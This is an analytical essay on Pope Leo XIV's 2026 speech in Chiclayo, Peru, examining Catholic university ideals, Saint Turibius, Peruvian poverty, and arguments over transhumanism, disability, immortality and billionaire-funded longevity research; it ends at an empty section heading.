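*Ex Corde Ecclesiae*, the John Paul II document that Leo cited, is still the official statement of what a Catholic university should do. John Paul II describes the university's work as the free search for the whole truth about nature, humanity and God. He asks researchers to bring the separate disciplines together, to keep faith and reason in conversation, and to consider the moral consequences of what they discover. In two other requests, which are close to what Leo said in Chiclayo, he asks Catholic universities to have the courage to tell society "uncomfortable truths" and to look for ways to admit poor students and members of minorities who have usually been shut out.

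Leo applies this when he demands that USAT remind politicians about conscience and the dignity of workers. That duty could be uncomfortable in Lambayeque. A tunnel about twenty kilometres long now carries water through the Andes to Olmos, north of Chiclayo, where it irrigates former desert. The authorities auctioned 38,000 hectares of the land in lots of at least 250 hectares, which no ordinary farmer could afford. Large companies bought most of it and now grow fruit and vegetables for export. They have created thousands of jobs and brought money into a dry region. A university that followed Leo's advice would study what those jobs pay and who lost water or land, and it would publish the results even if the companies were offering its graduates work.

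The free search for truth is hard to reconcile with supervision by a bishop. *Ex Corde Ecclesiae* requires Catholic theologians to be faithful to the Church's teaching and says that non-Catholics should not become a majority of the teachers. In 1967, a group of Catholic university presidents, mostly American, had instead claimed autonomy from every outside authority, including the clergy, in their Land O'Lakes statement.

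Peru had one of the worst disputes of this kind. In 2012, after years of conflict with the archbishop of Lima over its statutes and property, the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru lost the Vatican's permission to call itself pontifical or Catholic. The two sides did not reach an agreement until 2016. The university kept teaching and doing research in the meantime, which suggests that its scholarship did not depend on the archbishop. The problem hardly arises in most subjects, such as soil chemistry, because the Church has no doctrine about them. It does arise in embryology and in research on contraception, where a Catholic university has settled some of the moral questions in advance. In those fields the Church is a powerful institution with an interest in the answer, so the reasons for protecting the chemist from the mining company also apply to protecting the embryologist from the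 Church.

### Turibius of Mogrovejo

Leo's model for this is Turibius, the university's patron saint. Turibius was a lawyer working for the Inquisition in Granada, and not yet a priest, when Philip II of Spain chose him as Lima's second archbishop in the late 1570s. He arrived in 1581 and spent well over half of the next twenty-five years travelling through his enormous diocese, largely by mule and on foot. Crónica Viva quotes Leo in Spanish as saying that Turibius fell ill and suffered from "la incomprensión de los poderosos" (the incomprehension of the powerful). Turibius died in 1606 at Zaña, less than fifty kilometres from where Leo was speaking.

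Leo credits Turibius with writing one of the first catechisms in indigenous languages, which simplifies the history. Turibius called a council of bishops, which met in Lima in 1582 and 1583 and decided that indigenous people should learn the faith in their own languages. The Jesuit José de Acosta seems to have drafted most of the catechism's Spanish text, and a team translated it into Quechua and Aymara. Antonio Ricardo printed it in 1584 as the first book printed in South America. Friars in Mexico had been printing catechisms in Nahuatl for about forty years by then.

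Still, the example suits Leo's purposes. According to Lejtman, Leo described Turibius's learning of Quechua and Aymara as "la lógica de la encarnación", the logic of the incarnation. On this view, God became human among a particular people, so a teacher should also enter the world of those he teaches. Making everyone learn Spanish would have been more efficient. But Turibius accepted efficiency as a means, and he used a new printing press and a single approved text to reach hundreds of parishes whose priests had been improvising.

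Turibius did defend indigenous people, and Peru recently named him its patron of human rights. He disciplined priests who engaged in trade or exploited their parishioners. But his council also told bishops to take away the quipus, knotted record-keeping cords on which people preserved their old rites. He respected the people's languages far more than their religion. Someone who doesn't share his faith will think he used humane means to pursue an end without asking the Andean peoples whether they wanted it. This is a problem for Leo too, because a university can put its purpose before efficiency and still be wrong about that purpose.

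### Peru as a test

Peru's official statistics office classed 27.6% of the population as poor in 2024, up from 20.2% in 2019, before the pandemic. The rural rate was nearly 40%. Peru spends about 0.16% of its national income on research, compared with an average of about 2.7% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Peru's research spending comes to less than half a billion dollars a year for 34 million people, and Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore alone spends several times as much.

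With so little money, a Peruvian university can't ignore efficiency. In 2023, mosquito-borne dengue infected about a quarter of a million people in Peru and killed more than 400. The north was among the worst affected areas. A team in Chiclayo that wanted to help would have to work out which kind of mosquito control prevents the most cases for the money. It would be using a health economist's methods to do the research Leo asked for, which narrows social distances.

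In 2024, a little under 60% of Peruvian households had an internet connection, but only about a fifth of rural households did. Many more people go online by phone. Leo hopes that education will take students beyond "mere connection" to real relationships, but a student in an Andean village may first need a connection.

Leo's warning about producing only skilled labour needs the most adjustment, because a family that has sold land to pay the fees wants a degree mainly for the marketable skill it provides. About 70% of Peruvian workers have informal jobs, without a proper contract or social insurance, and so do more than a third of those who went to university. By one estimate from about 2012, around 40% of graduates had jobs that did not need a degree.

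Many Peruvian universities were not even producing a skilled workforce. Between 2016 and 2021, a new regulator checked the country's universities against basic standards and refused licences to about fifty institutions. USAT got its licence in 2018, while Leo was Grand Chancellor. The standards required universities to help students find work, so a fairly utilitarian rule protected students from colleges that had taken their money and taught them little. This is consistent with Leo's sentence, because he objected to producing *only* a skilled workforce, and a Peruvian university has to train students for work before it can do more.

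His general suspicion of measuring by output has better support. Some Peruvian universities want more knowledge but pay their staff bonuses for publications, because those are easy to count. In 2023 journalists reported that academics there had been buying places as authors on papers they had not written.

### The Fields medallists' complaint

Terence Tao and twenty-four other Fields medallists made a similar complaint, with no religious purpose, in a declaration of 11 September 2026. They said that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating its famous problems as a benchmark, when a solution is only a proxy for understanding.

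For a long time, solving open problems was an excellent proxy for advancing mathematical understanding. Only people could solve them, and whoever solved one had nearly always understood something new and could explain it to colleagues. Hardly anybody needed to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true, but to prove it in the 1990s, Andrew Wiles had to establish a deep link between two distant areas of mathematics, and others have been building on that link ever since. A company that directs a model at a list of problems may get the proofs without anyone learning much from them. Leo describes the same mistake, in which people pursue a measurable result and lose what made it valuable.

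Leo, whose first degree was in mathematics, would probably agree with the medallists, but he would add that understanding leads towards God, while they treat it as good in itself. They also have a professional interest in this view, since people who care only about answers have less need of mathematicians.

There are good replies to the medallists' argument. People can study a machine's proof and understand it afterwards, as they have always done with one another's proofs. Sometimes people need only the answer. An engineer in Lambayeque, where El Niño brings disastrous floods, would gladly use an accurate forecast from a model that nobody fully understands. The argument is much harder to resist in teaching, because a student who hands in a program's correct proof as homework has learned nothing, and the lecturer already knew the answer.

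## Transhumanism and the claim that limits are not defects

Leo extended his criticism of efficiency to the human body. Saldarriaga Valverde, for América TV, quotes his warning in Spanish against the illusion of "seres humanos optimizados", human beings optimised by cybernetics and biotechnology. *Pope Leo slams trans, posthumanist ideology, urges followers to embrace life* (Stevenson, 2026) uses "perfected" in its English wording, which comes partly from the pope's own post on X. "Optimised" is the better word, because people optimise machines and budgets, and because many transhumanists deny that they want perfection.

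Leo criticised transhumanism and posthumanism together. He called their promise a mirage, which implies that technology will not, "sooner or later", eliminate disease, pain, ageing and death. His remark that a limit is not a factory defect is a separate objection, which would still apply if a company answered the first by learning to stop ageing.

### What transhumanists want

The English biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay of that title. He hoped that humanity as a whole could go beyond its present condition, with "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He expected this to come from science, better social conditions and a fuller use of people's abilities, and he did not promise an end to death. Huxley was also a leading eugenicist, which is one reason many disabled people distrust the movement that adopted the term.

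That movement dates from around 1990, when the philosopher Max More defined transhumanism as a group of philosophies that seek to guide people towards a posthuman condition. In *A Letter to Mother Nature* (1999), More thanks nature for her work, then complains that she left people vulnerable to disease and forgot to give them an "operating manual". He says they will no longer put up with "the tyranny of aging and death". The letter is a strong example of the view Leo rejects, which treats human limits as defects in a product.

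The Transhumanist Declaration is more cautious. An international group drafted it in 1998, and the organisation Humanity+ adopted the current version in 2009. Its supporters "envision the possibility" of overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth. They do not predict this will happen, and they warn that people could misuse new technologies and lose most of what they value. The Declaration's goal also covers only involuntary suffering, which excludes suffering that people choose, such as the pain of running a marathon. David Pearce, a British philosopher who helped to found the movement's main organisation, wants to abolish all suffering, in animals as well as people.

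So Leo describes the movement's hopes fairly but overstates its confidence. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded that organisation with Pearce, is at least as well known for arguing that new technology might wipe out humanity as for hoping it will improve people.

### Two kinds of posthumanism

In *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being that far exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology in at least one of three general capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking, and feeling. Someone who stayed fit for 300 years would therefore count, even if their memory and emotional capacity were ordinary. On this definition, posthumanism is what transhumanism leads to, and Leo's description covers both.

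In university humanities departments, "posthumanism" usually means something else. Scholars such as Rosi Braidotti and Cary Wolfe criticise the idea that the human being, and especially the independent, rational man of European philosophy, is the measure of everything. They study how people depend on animals, machines and ecosystems. Wolfe regards transhumanism as the opposite of his own position, because transhumanists want more of the mastery he distrusts. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), rejected fantasies of disembodied immortality and hoped for a posthumanism that "recognizes and celebrates finitude as a condition of human being".

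Her phrase is close to what Leo said in Chiclayo, so his description is wrong about posthumanists like her. He would still disagree with them, since they think humans should not be at the centre, and Bishop Farfán had just welcomed him with a call to put the human person back there. Stevenson defines posthumanism as the idea that humans are no different from other animals or matter, which is a crude version of academic posthumanism and doesn't match the passage he quotes.

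In a footnote to *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican had already distinguished transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome biological limits, from posthumanists, who expect the changes to go so far that the result may no longer be human. It objected that both groups treat the body as an obstacle rather than as part of who a person is. *Dignitas Personae* (2008), from the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, had raised a more social objection, that genetic enhancement would encourage a eugenic mentality and stigmatise people who lacked the favoured qualities.

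Leo treats the subject more fully in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. Hale (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV Takes On Silicon Valley’s Immortality Dream in Chiclayo*, an admiring newsletter account of the visit, traces the theology of the speech to that encyclical. Since Leo welcomes the benefits of biotechnology in the encyclical, he cannot have meant in Chiclayo to condemn every device that changes a body.

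### From fragility to solidarity

Leo argues that limits are valuable because people who recognise their fragility notice what others need and become open to God. He says that believing the myth of self-sufficiency makes people selfish and leads them to discard the weak. In his view, solidarity and openness to God are what make human beings great, so the limits that lead people to them are a condition of that greatness.

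Reports differ on what Leo said causes selfishness. Hale quotes him as saying that the myth of self-sufficiency "locks us in selfishness and leads us to discard the weak". ICN, INFOVATICANA and Saldarriaga Valverde also name self-sufficiency as the cause, but Crónica Viva names a transcendence based on privilege. The difference is important because if privilege were the problem, sharing the technology equally would solve it, whereas self-sufficiency would be a problem even if everybody had it.

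The majority is almost certainly right. Crónica Viva puts only the second half of the sentence in quotation marks, and the words about privilege are its own. Leo had mentioned both transcendence and the privilege of millionaires shortly before, so a reporter working quickly could easily have combined the two.

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued the first half of this more fully in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). Everyone starts life as a helpless infant, most people are ill or injured at some time, and many end up frail. They survive because others look after them without first working out what they will get in return. People who forget that they were once dependent are likely to resent those who are dependent now. MacIntyre thinks philosophers have neglected the virtues people need for giving and receiving care because they have written as if the typical human were a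 healthy adult.

Michael Sandel, an American political philosopher, argued in *The Case against Perfection* (2004) that overcoming limits could weaken solidarity. People share the cost of illness partly because they don't know who will fall ill. Suppose one person in a hundred will need a £10,000 treatment. If nobody knows who it will be, all hundred have a reason to pay £100 each into a common fund. If a test identifies that person, the other ninety-nine can save their money by leaving the fund, and he has to pay the full £10,000 himself. Sandel fears that people who had designed their own good health would feel even less obliged to those who had not. A government can keep the fund from collapsing by making everyone contribute, as many countries do, but this depends on voters' support.

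The psychological evidence is more mixed than either philosopher's account. Daniel Lim and David DeSteno found in *Suffering and Compassion* (2016) that people who had lived through more severe adversity tended to be more compassionate and to help more. This correlation supports Leo. But in a 1990 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues reminded Christian students of their own deaths and found that they then judged a fellow Christian more favourably and a Jewish person less so. Twenty-one laboratories later repeated a similar experiment and found no such effect. Reminders of death do not seem to reliably change how people treat others, at least in a laboratory. Leo could answer that he was talking about people who *accept* their fragility, which takes longer than an experiment.

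Leo offered Saint Turibius as his example. In the passage Crónica Viva quotes, he said that the archbishop reached his physical limit on exhausting journeys and transformed Peru "precisamente" (precisely) through a life so tested. Exhaustion may well have taught Turibius something about the people he visited, who were often exhausted too, though with a stronger body he might also have visited more of them.

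### Every limit, or being limited at all?

The singular "el límite" can mean each particular limit or the fact of being limited, and the argument is very different in the two cases.

If Leo means every limit, spectacles are a counterexample, because they let people read after fifty without taking away any of their greatness. The Dominican friar Giordano da Pisa praised them in a sermon in Florence in 1306, when spectacles were less than twenty years old, as one of the best and most necessary arts in the world.

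Vaccines are a harder case for anyone who defends the claim by allowing treatment and forbidding enhancement. Spectacles bring poor eyes up to the normal standard. But people normally have no protection against smallpox, so the vaccine gave them an ability that healthy bodies lack. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Removing a limit through vaccination also protects people whose immune systems are too weak for a vaccine to work, because their neighbours no longer infect them.

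The word "cybernetics" suggests technology such as brain implants. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, whose speech had become very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tried to talk, a computer worked out the words with about 97% accuracy, from a vocabulary of 125,000, and read them out in a voice modelled on his old one. He used the system to converse for hundreds of hours. By Leo's standard of lasting human bonds, this is what he would want technology to do. A healthy executive who had the same operation to answer emails faster would be much closer to the optimised human Leo described, so judging an implant by his standard requires knowing what it is used for.

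Leo had recently been a patient himself. Hale notes that he spoke a month after surgery for lung cancer. Human Events, the conservative American outlet that published Stevenson's article, reported on 18 October that surgeons at Rome's Gemelli hospital had removed the lower lobe of his right lung and that he went home four days later. He flew to South America less than four weeks after the operation.

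Having the operation was consistent with his teaching, because he has never said that people should refuse treatment. But it does show that he can't think every limit is worth keeping. The operation also fits his argument against self-sufficiency, since a patient under anaesthetic depends on other people. Saint Paul, whose letters probably influenced much of the speech's language about weakness, evidently thought it reasonable to ask for relief. He wrote that he had asked God three times to take away a "thorn" in his flesh before he accepted that power is made perfect in weakness.

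If Leo means only that being limited is a condition of greatness, the claim is much easier to defend. A person who could do everything at once would never have to choose, and one who needed nobody would have no use for friends. The headline of an editorial in the Lima daily La República, *La imperfección humana es la condición de su libertad* (2026), replaces greatness with freedom, and the point about choosing supports that version too. But no proposed technology would remove this kind of limit. People who never aged would still be ignorant of most things, would still be in one place at a time, and could still be lonely. On this reading Leo is right, but transhumanists can agree with him without changing their aims.

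To object to transhumanism, Leo needs the intermediate claim that a few particular limits contribute so much to human life that people should not try to remove them. Ageing and death are the obvious candidates, but the line about factory defects doesn't supply an argument about either of them specifically.

### María Guzmán and her son

Before Leo spoke, María Guzmán, who teaches at USAT, described the life of her son Agustín, who lives with more limits than most people. She is also a computer engineer, according to Zazoom's *Al Papa la testimonianza della madre di un ragazzo autistico* (2026), an Italian summary of a Vatican News report. According to Hale, Agustín is twenty and has autism, cancer and Lennox-Gastaut syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy that begins in childhood and often resists drugs. Guzmán called him "our ladder to heaven" and said he brings the family closer to God.

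Leo thanked her for her faithfulness and called her testimony a blessing, according to Zazoom's *María mamma di Agustín* (2026). She then told the Vatican's reporters in an interview that families with disabled children need visibility and public awareness, and should not have to feel uncomfortable when they go out in the street.

Her testimony is better evidence for Leo's argument than anything in the speech. She says her family found God through the very dependent son they looked after for twenty years, and there is no reason to doubt her. But this is evidence about one family, and others in the same position have lost their faith or broken apart. It also doesn't show that Agustín's illnesses are good for him. His three conditions call for different answers. Many autistic people do not want a cure and regard autism as part of who they are, but hardly anyone thinks that about cancer. Seizures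 that drugs can't control are dangerous, and doctors treat some people with Lennox-Gastaut syndrome by implanting a device that stimulates a nerve in the neck, a modest form of cybernetics.

Disability scholars raise similar objections. In *The Case for Conserving Disability* (2012), Rosemarie Garland-Thomson argued that disability is a resource, because disabled people know things about bodies and dependence that others don't, and that a society that eliminated them would be worse off. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in *The Minority Body* (2016) that being physically disabled is a way of being different and does not by itself make a life worse. Gregor Wolbring, a biochemist who was born without legs because his mother had taken thalidomide, sees transhumanism as an extension of prejudice against disabled people, because it makes the enhanced body the standard and so treats every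 ordinary body as defective.

Tom Shakespeare, a British sociologist who has restricted growth and later became paralysed, is more willing to call impairment a problem. In *Disability Rights and Wrongs* (2006) he wrote that people are disabled by society and by their bodies. Ramps don't relieve pain, so he supports medical research as well as civil rights. Some transhumanists go further and claim disabled people as allies. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, argued in 2001 for "morphological freedom", the right to change one's body or leave it as it is. Under this right, nobody could make a deaf person accept an implant. Wolbring could reply that a formal right gives little protection if employers come to expect the implant.

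The Australian comedian and campaigner Stella Young, who used a wheelchair, also objected in 2014 to the way able-bodied people tell stories like Agustín's. She complained that they treat disabled people as sources of inspiration who put other people's troubles into perspective. Vatican News wrote in its headline that Agustín "teaches us the essential". Leo risks doing the same, because he explains the value of fragility mostly by what it does for the people who witness it. His Church also teaches that Agustín has full dignity whether or not anybody learns from him, and this is the better answer to Young.

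### Would endless life be boring?

Ending ageing would not make anyone immortal, because people would still die from accidents, infections and murder. If a person's chance of dying each year stayed at *q*, they would live about another 1/*q* years on average, and half of a large group would be dead after about 0.69/*q* years. In a rich country, a young adult's yearly risk is very roughly 1 in 2,000. At that risk, people would live another 2,000 years on average, and half would be dead within about 1,400. Philosophers have mostly argued about living for ever, so their conclusions do not automatically apply to a very long life.

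Bernard Williams gave the most famous argument that immortality would be bad in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek, in which Elina Makropulos has drunk an elixir and been forty-two for three hundred years. She has become cold and bored, and eventually refuses another dose. Williams thought her boredom was unavoidable. He argued that people keep going because of "categorical" desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, which give them a reason to stay alive. A wish for lunch gives them no such reason, because they want lunch only on the assumption that they will be alive to eat it.

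He then argued that endless life would offer Elina nothing she could want, whether or not her character changed. If it stayed the same, everything that could interest a person of that character would eventually have happened to her, and her categorical desires would run out. If it kept changing so that new desires replaced the old ones, she would have little reason to care now about the future of the very different person she would become.

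John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures, such as good food, music, sex and prayer, which people can keep enjoying if they space them out. Some other experiences do lose their appeal after one time. For example, a person who climbs a mountain to prove that he can may have no wish to climb it again. Fischer also pointed out that people change a great deal between the ages of ten and seventy without concluding that their later lives belong to strangers, so gradual change over centuries need not be worse.

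Fischer seems to have the better argument. Williams shows that some people would get bored, and perhaps that anyone might after long enough, but he gives no reason why everyone must. Even if he is right about eternity, his argument gives very little reason to oppose living to 150. He did not think that people usually die at the right time, and he accepted that death is generally an evil when it comes before boredom sets in.

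### Kass and the dragon

Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who later chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, objected to much more modest extensions of life. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001), he argued that mortality has four benefits: it keeps people interested in life, makes them serious about using their time, allows them to love what is beautiful because it will fade, and makes courage and self-sacrifice possible. He asked whether professional tennis players would really enjoy playing 25% more games. He found the Greek gods, who cannot die, shallow compared with Homer's heroes.

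The argument about courage is the weakest. Ageless people could still die in a fire, and a firefighter with a thousand years ahead of her would be risking far more than one with forty. There is also some historical evidence about seriousness. A twenty-year-old in England could expect to live to about sixty in the 1840s, and can expect to live past eighty today. If mortality worked the way Kass describes, people should have become noticeably more frivolous as they gained those twenty years. It isn't obvious that they have, though this would be hard to measure.

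Bostrom replied to this style of argument with *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), in which a dragon represents ageing. The dragon demands thousands of people every day, and later a hundred thousand, which is roughly the number ageing kills daily in the real world. Nobody can beat it, so the king builds railways to deliver the victims on time, and wise men say that being eaten gives life its meaning. When engineers propose a missile, a distinguished moralist objects that a finite life is a blessing. A small boy whose grandmother the dragon has taken shouts that the dragon is bad. The missile works, and the king realises that many people would still be alive if he had started sooner.

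This is very effective as a story about motives, because people who can't escape something have a strong reason to persuade themselves that it is good for them. In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord turned that suspicion into a test. Anyone who thinks longer lives would be worse should say whether shorter lives would be better, and someone who rejects both has to explain why the present length happens to be best. Leo would surely not want people to die at forty, and he had a tumour removed at seventy-one, so he has to give that explanation as much as Kass does.

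But the fable makes the case too easy, because the dragon contributes nothing and killing it has no side effects. Ageing also leads older people to make room for younger ones in jobs and governments, and a dictator who never aged would be a serious problem. These are reasons to be cautious about longer lives, but they don't show that ageing is good for the person who ages. People could also deal with some of these problems through ordinary politics, such as term limits.

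### Eternal life and endless life

Christians are in an odd position in this debate because they hope to live for ever. Catholic doctrine also takes a more negative view of death than Leo's sentence suggests. Paul called death the last enemy, and *Gaudium et Spes* teaches that people are right to recoil from it and would have been free of bodily death if they had not sinned. Leo can still deny that death is a factory defect, because the Church regards it as damage that came later, but it is harder to see how damage can be the condition of human greatness.

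In *Spe Salvi* (2007), his encyclical on hope, Benedict XVI asked whether people really want to live eternally and admitted that many do not, because going on for ever seems "more like a curse than a gift". He quoted Saint Ambrose, who told mourners at his brother's funeral in the fourth century that death was not part of nature from the start but that God gave it as a remedy, and that immortality without grace is a burden. Benedict thought people don't want to die but also don't want this life to continue indefinitely, and that these wishes conflict.

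Benedict's solution is that eternal life differs in kind from an endless succession of days. He compared it to plunging into an ocean of infinite love, in a moment where before and after no longer exist. Williams had written that "nothing less will do for eternity than something that makes boredom unthinkable", and Benedict in effect offers that, because boredom takes time and could not occur in such a moment. It remains an open question whether a person can experience anything outside time, and Benedict allowed that the idea can only be glimpsed.

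In his 2010 Easter Vigil sermon, Benedict XVI added a more practical objection. If medicine let people live for several hundred years, he said, humanity would become extraordinarily old, there would be no room for the young, and the capacity for innovation would die. This objection applies more to a world of frail 300-year-olds with few children than to one where people stay physically thirty, though they might still cling to their opinions and jobs.

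These passages explain why a longer life could not replace what Christians hope for. *Gaudium et Spes* likewise says that prolonging biological life cannot satisfy the desire for a higher one. None of this makes a longer life wrong. The Catechism lets patients refuse treatment whose burdens are out of proportion to its benefits, but a safe, cheap pill that slowed ageing seems unlikely to impose such burdens.

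The doctrine of the resurrection also helps to show which limits Leo can have in mind. Christians believe that the risen body will not fall ill, age or die. Leo therefore can't think that human greatness depends on those limits, since people would then be less great in heaven than on earth. The one limit that remains in heaven is that people are creatures who depend on God for their existence and happiness. Leo must mean this limit, which medicine can't remove.

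Christian transhumanists start from the same doctrine but draw the opposite conclusion about technology. The Christian Transhumanist Association, a small and mostly American group, affirms that Christ calls people to help renew creation by "working against illness, hunger, oppression, injustice, and death". Its members point out that Jesus healed the blind and did not tell them that blindness was a condition of their greatness. The Protestant theologian Ronald Cole-Turner, who edited *Transhumanism and Transcendence* (2011), has stressed that the idea is old. Dante invented the verb "trasumanar", to pass beyond the human, to describe what happened to him as he rose into Paradise.

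Dante, though, believed that grace lifts people beyond the human. Leo and the Christian transhumanists disagree mainly about the role of grace, specifically whether trying to defeat ageing is one more work of healing or an attempt to do without God. The disagreement is narrower than his speech suggests, since most of them don't believe that engineers can produce salvation, and he doesn't believe that patients should refuse a cure. The answer depends a good deal on who is making the attempt and why. A researcher who wants her patients to reach 120 in good health may have no illusions about self-sufficiency. In *Spe Salvi*, Benedict directs his warning at people who expect science to redeem them.

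In August, Leo had put his view more gently than he did in Chiclayo, in terms that don't rule out taking the pill. According to Hale, he told a congregation at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, that true beauty lies in revealing the signs of love rather than in hiding the signs of age.

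## Immortality as a privilege of millionaires

Leo turned to money right after listing what transhumanists hope technology will abolish. In the English text that Stevenson quotes, he calls scientific progress "a supreme achievement of human intelligence" and says that, for precisely this reason, nobody should mistake it for "a privilege reserved for millionaires seeking immortality" while whole peoples are poor and oppressed.

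People tend to drop the opening clause. The summary line of O'Connell's article replaces most of it with an ellipsis, which makes Leo sound as if he distrusts science. In the full sentence, he objects that science is too great an achievement to serve so few people. Catholic social teaching has a related principle, the universal destination of goods, according to which God meant the goods of the earth for everyone and owners must use their property with that in mind.

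Crónica Viva quotes the Spanish as "un privilegio para millonarios" (a privilege for millionaires), without the word "reserved", so the English sounds a little more like a claim about who will get the treatment. Some reporters working in Spanish also read it that way. The news agency EFE, in El Pregonero's *Papa alerta en Perú del riesgo* (2026), reports Leo's warning that scientific advances could become a privilege only for millionaires. In INFOVATICANA's summary, the promises of immortality become the privilege.

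Leo could be complaining that rich people decide what scientists work on, that only rich people will get the results, or that living forever is the wrong goal while other people lack food and medicine. His words best fit the complaint about the goal, since "while" puts the immortality seekers next to people who are suffering now, and he mentions no treatment that the rich already have. His earlier remark about those who design and control technology partly supports the complaint about who decides. The press mostly reported the complaint about access, which is the easiest to test.

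### Bryan Johnson and Peter Thiel

Leo named nobody. Hale says so, and then names two Americans himself.

Bryan Johnson made his fortune from Braintree, a payments company that PayPal bought for $800 million in 2013. He now spends $2 million a year on slowing his own ageing, according to *‘Biohacker’ Bryan Johnson* (Cleave, 2026), a Telegraph interview from three weeks before the speech. He takes dozens of pills a day. For six months he also took part in monthly plasma exchanges, and in one he received a litre of plasma from his teenage son. He stopped the exchanges after detecting no benefit.

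Johnson asked Cleave, "Why do I need to defend that life is good?" He also placed himself "in that same lineage" as Jesus, the Buddha and Mohammed, because they too told people how to understand death and what to do about it. Hale reports that he also boasted of having done more against death in two years than Jesus had in two thousand. In July 2026 Johnson learned that he had an incurable autoimmune disease, as Prada reported in *Bryan Johnson's Quest for Immortality Hits a Snag* (2026). The diagnosis shows very little about whether ageing can be slowed, because he is a single case and takes dozens of pills at once.

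Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, has argued against death for longer. In *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), he wrote that he stood against "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual". He told the New Yorker in 2011 that "probably the most extreme form of inequality" was between the living and the dead. Leo would presumably reply that the rich already tend to outlive the poor.

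Thiel, an unorthodox Christian, told the New York Times in a 2025 interview that Christians should criticize transhumanism for not going far enough, since it would change people's bodies but not their souls. His objection resembles Leo's remark about technology without a soul. But according to the Guardian, which obtained recordings of private lectures Thiel gave in San Francisco in autumn 2025, he worried that Vice-President JD Vance, whose career he had funded, was "too close to the pope". He said he had heard of fights between the two and hoped for more.

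Neither man is typical of millionaires. The bank UBS counts nearly sixty million people with more than a million dollars in assets, and most of them probably have a house and a pension and are not trying to live forever.

### What the drugs do

Nobody has yet shown that any treatment lengthens human life by slowing ageing. The results in mice are much better.

Rapamycin, a drug for transplant patients, has the strongest record. It blocks a protein called mTOR, which drives cells to grow when food is plentiful. In 2009 three American laboratories reported giving it to mice that were 600 days old, roughly equivalent to a 60-year-old person. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. In 2025 a team in Germany combined rapamycin with trametinib, a cancer drug, and extended median lifespan by about 35% in females and 27% in males.

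The evidence for rapamycin in people is thin. A related drug improved older volunteers' response to a flu vaccine by about 20% in 2014, but another drug of the same kind failed to prevent respiratory illness in a large trial in 2019. In the PEARL trial, which reported full results in 2025, 114 healthy adults completed 48 weeks on rapamycin or a placebo. Rapamycin did not reduce the fat around their organs, the trial's main measure, though women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain. Johnson took rapamycin for almost five years and stopped in 2024, blaming it for infections, raised blood sugar and a faster resting heartbeat.

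### Aged cells and reprogrammed ones

A second approach is to clear out senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay in the body and release inflammatory chemicals. In 2016, researchers at the Mayo Clinic engineered mice so that a drug would kill many of these cells, and the mice's median lifespan rose by about a quarter. Two years later, another group gave very old mice an ordinary drug combination with a similar effect. Their median remaining life was 36% longer, but the gain as a share of their total lifespan was much smaller.

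Unity Biotechnology, a Californian company whose backers included Thiel and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, tried to turn this into medicine. Its drug for arthritic knees did no better than a placebo in a trial of 183 patients in 2020. An eye drug then missed the main goal of its trial in 2025, and the company began to shut down.

Cell reprogramming is the most ambitious approach. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka turned adult mouse cells back into something like embryonic stem cells by adding four proteins. Mice that get too much of this treatment develop tumours, so researchers try to stop partway, when a cell has become younger but is still a skin or nerve cell. In 2024 the company Rejuvenate Bio reported using three of the proteins in mice that were 124 weeks old. Treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with about 9 for the others. That roughly doubled their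 remaining life but made their whole life only about 7% longer.

In January 2026 American regulators allowed Life Biosciences, a Boston company, to begin the first human trial of partial reprogramming. Doctors will inject the treatment into the eyes of people with glaucoma or a similar injury to the optic nerve. The trial mainly tests safety, and even if the treatment restores some sight, the results will show almost nothing about its effect on lifespan.

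### Who pays, and who chooses

Thiel's $3.5 million pledge in 2006, which Hale mentions, is small compared with later investments. Altos Labs started in 2022 with $3 billion for reprogramming, from investors who reportedly included Bezos. Google's Calico and its partner AbbVie have committed at least $2.5 billion to their joint work since 2014. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten healthy years to human life. NewLimit, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Brian Armstrong co-founded, raised $130 million in 2025. The Saudi state also funds longevity research through its Hevolution Foundation, which has announced a budget of up to $1 billion a year but had committed only around $400 million in its first few years.

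The complaint that the rich choose what scientists study is largely true of longevity research. By one industry count, which defines longevity companies broadly, investors put about $8.5 billion into them in 2024. Research on neglected diseases, such as malaria, tuberculosis and sleeping sickness, gets about $4 billion a year from all sources.

The case of metformin shows the distorted choice most clearly. This diabetes drug costs a few cents a tablet, and for about a decade the American physician Nir Barzilai has been trying to run a trial called TAME to find out whether it delays several diseases of old age at once. He wants 3,000 volunteers and about $50 million, less than 2% of what Altos started with, and in 2025 he was still short of the money. The drug may not work, since on its own it did little for lifespan in the most careful mouse studies. If it does work, a farmer in Lambayeque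 could afford it. But nobody wants to pay for the trial, partly because metformin is cheap and has been off patent for years, so no company could earn much from a good result.

But private money does sometimes help the poor. The Gates Foundation is among the largest funders of research on neglected diseases, and Bill Gates chose to fund malaria research as freely as Bezos chose to fund reprogramming. So Leo's complaint here has to be that so few people decide what gets funded, or that they usually decide in their own favour.

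### What AI leaders predicted

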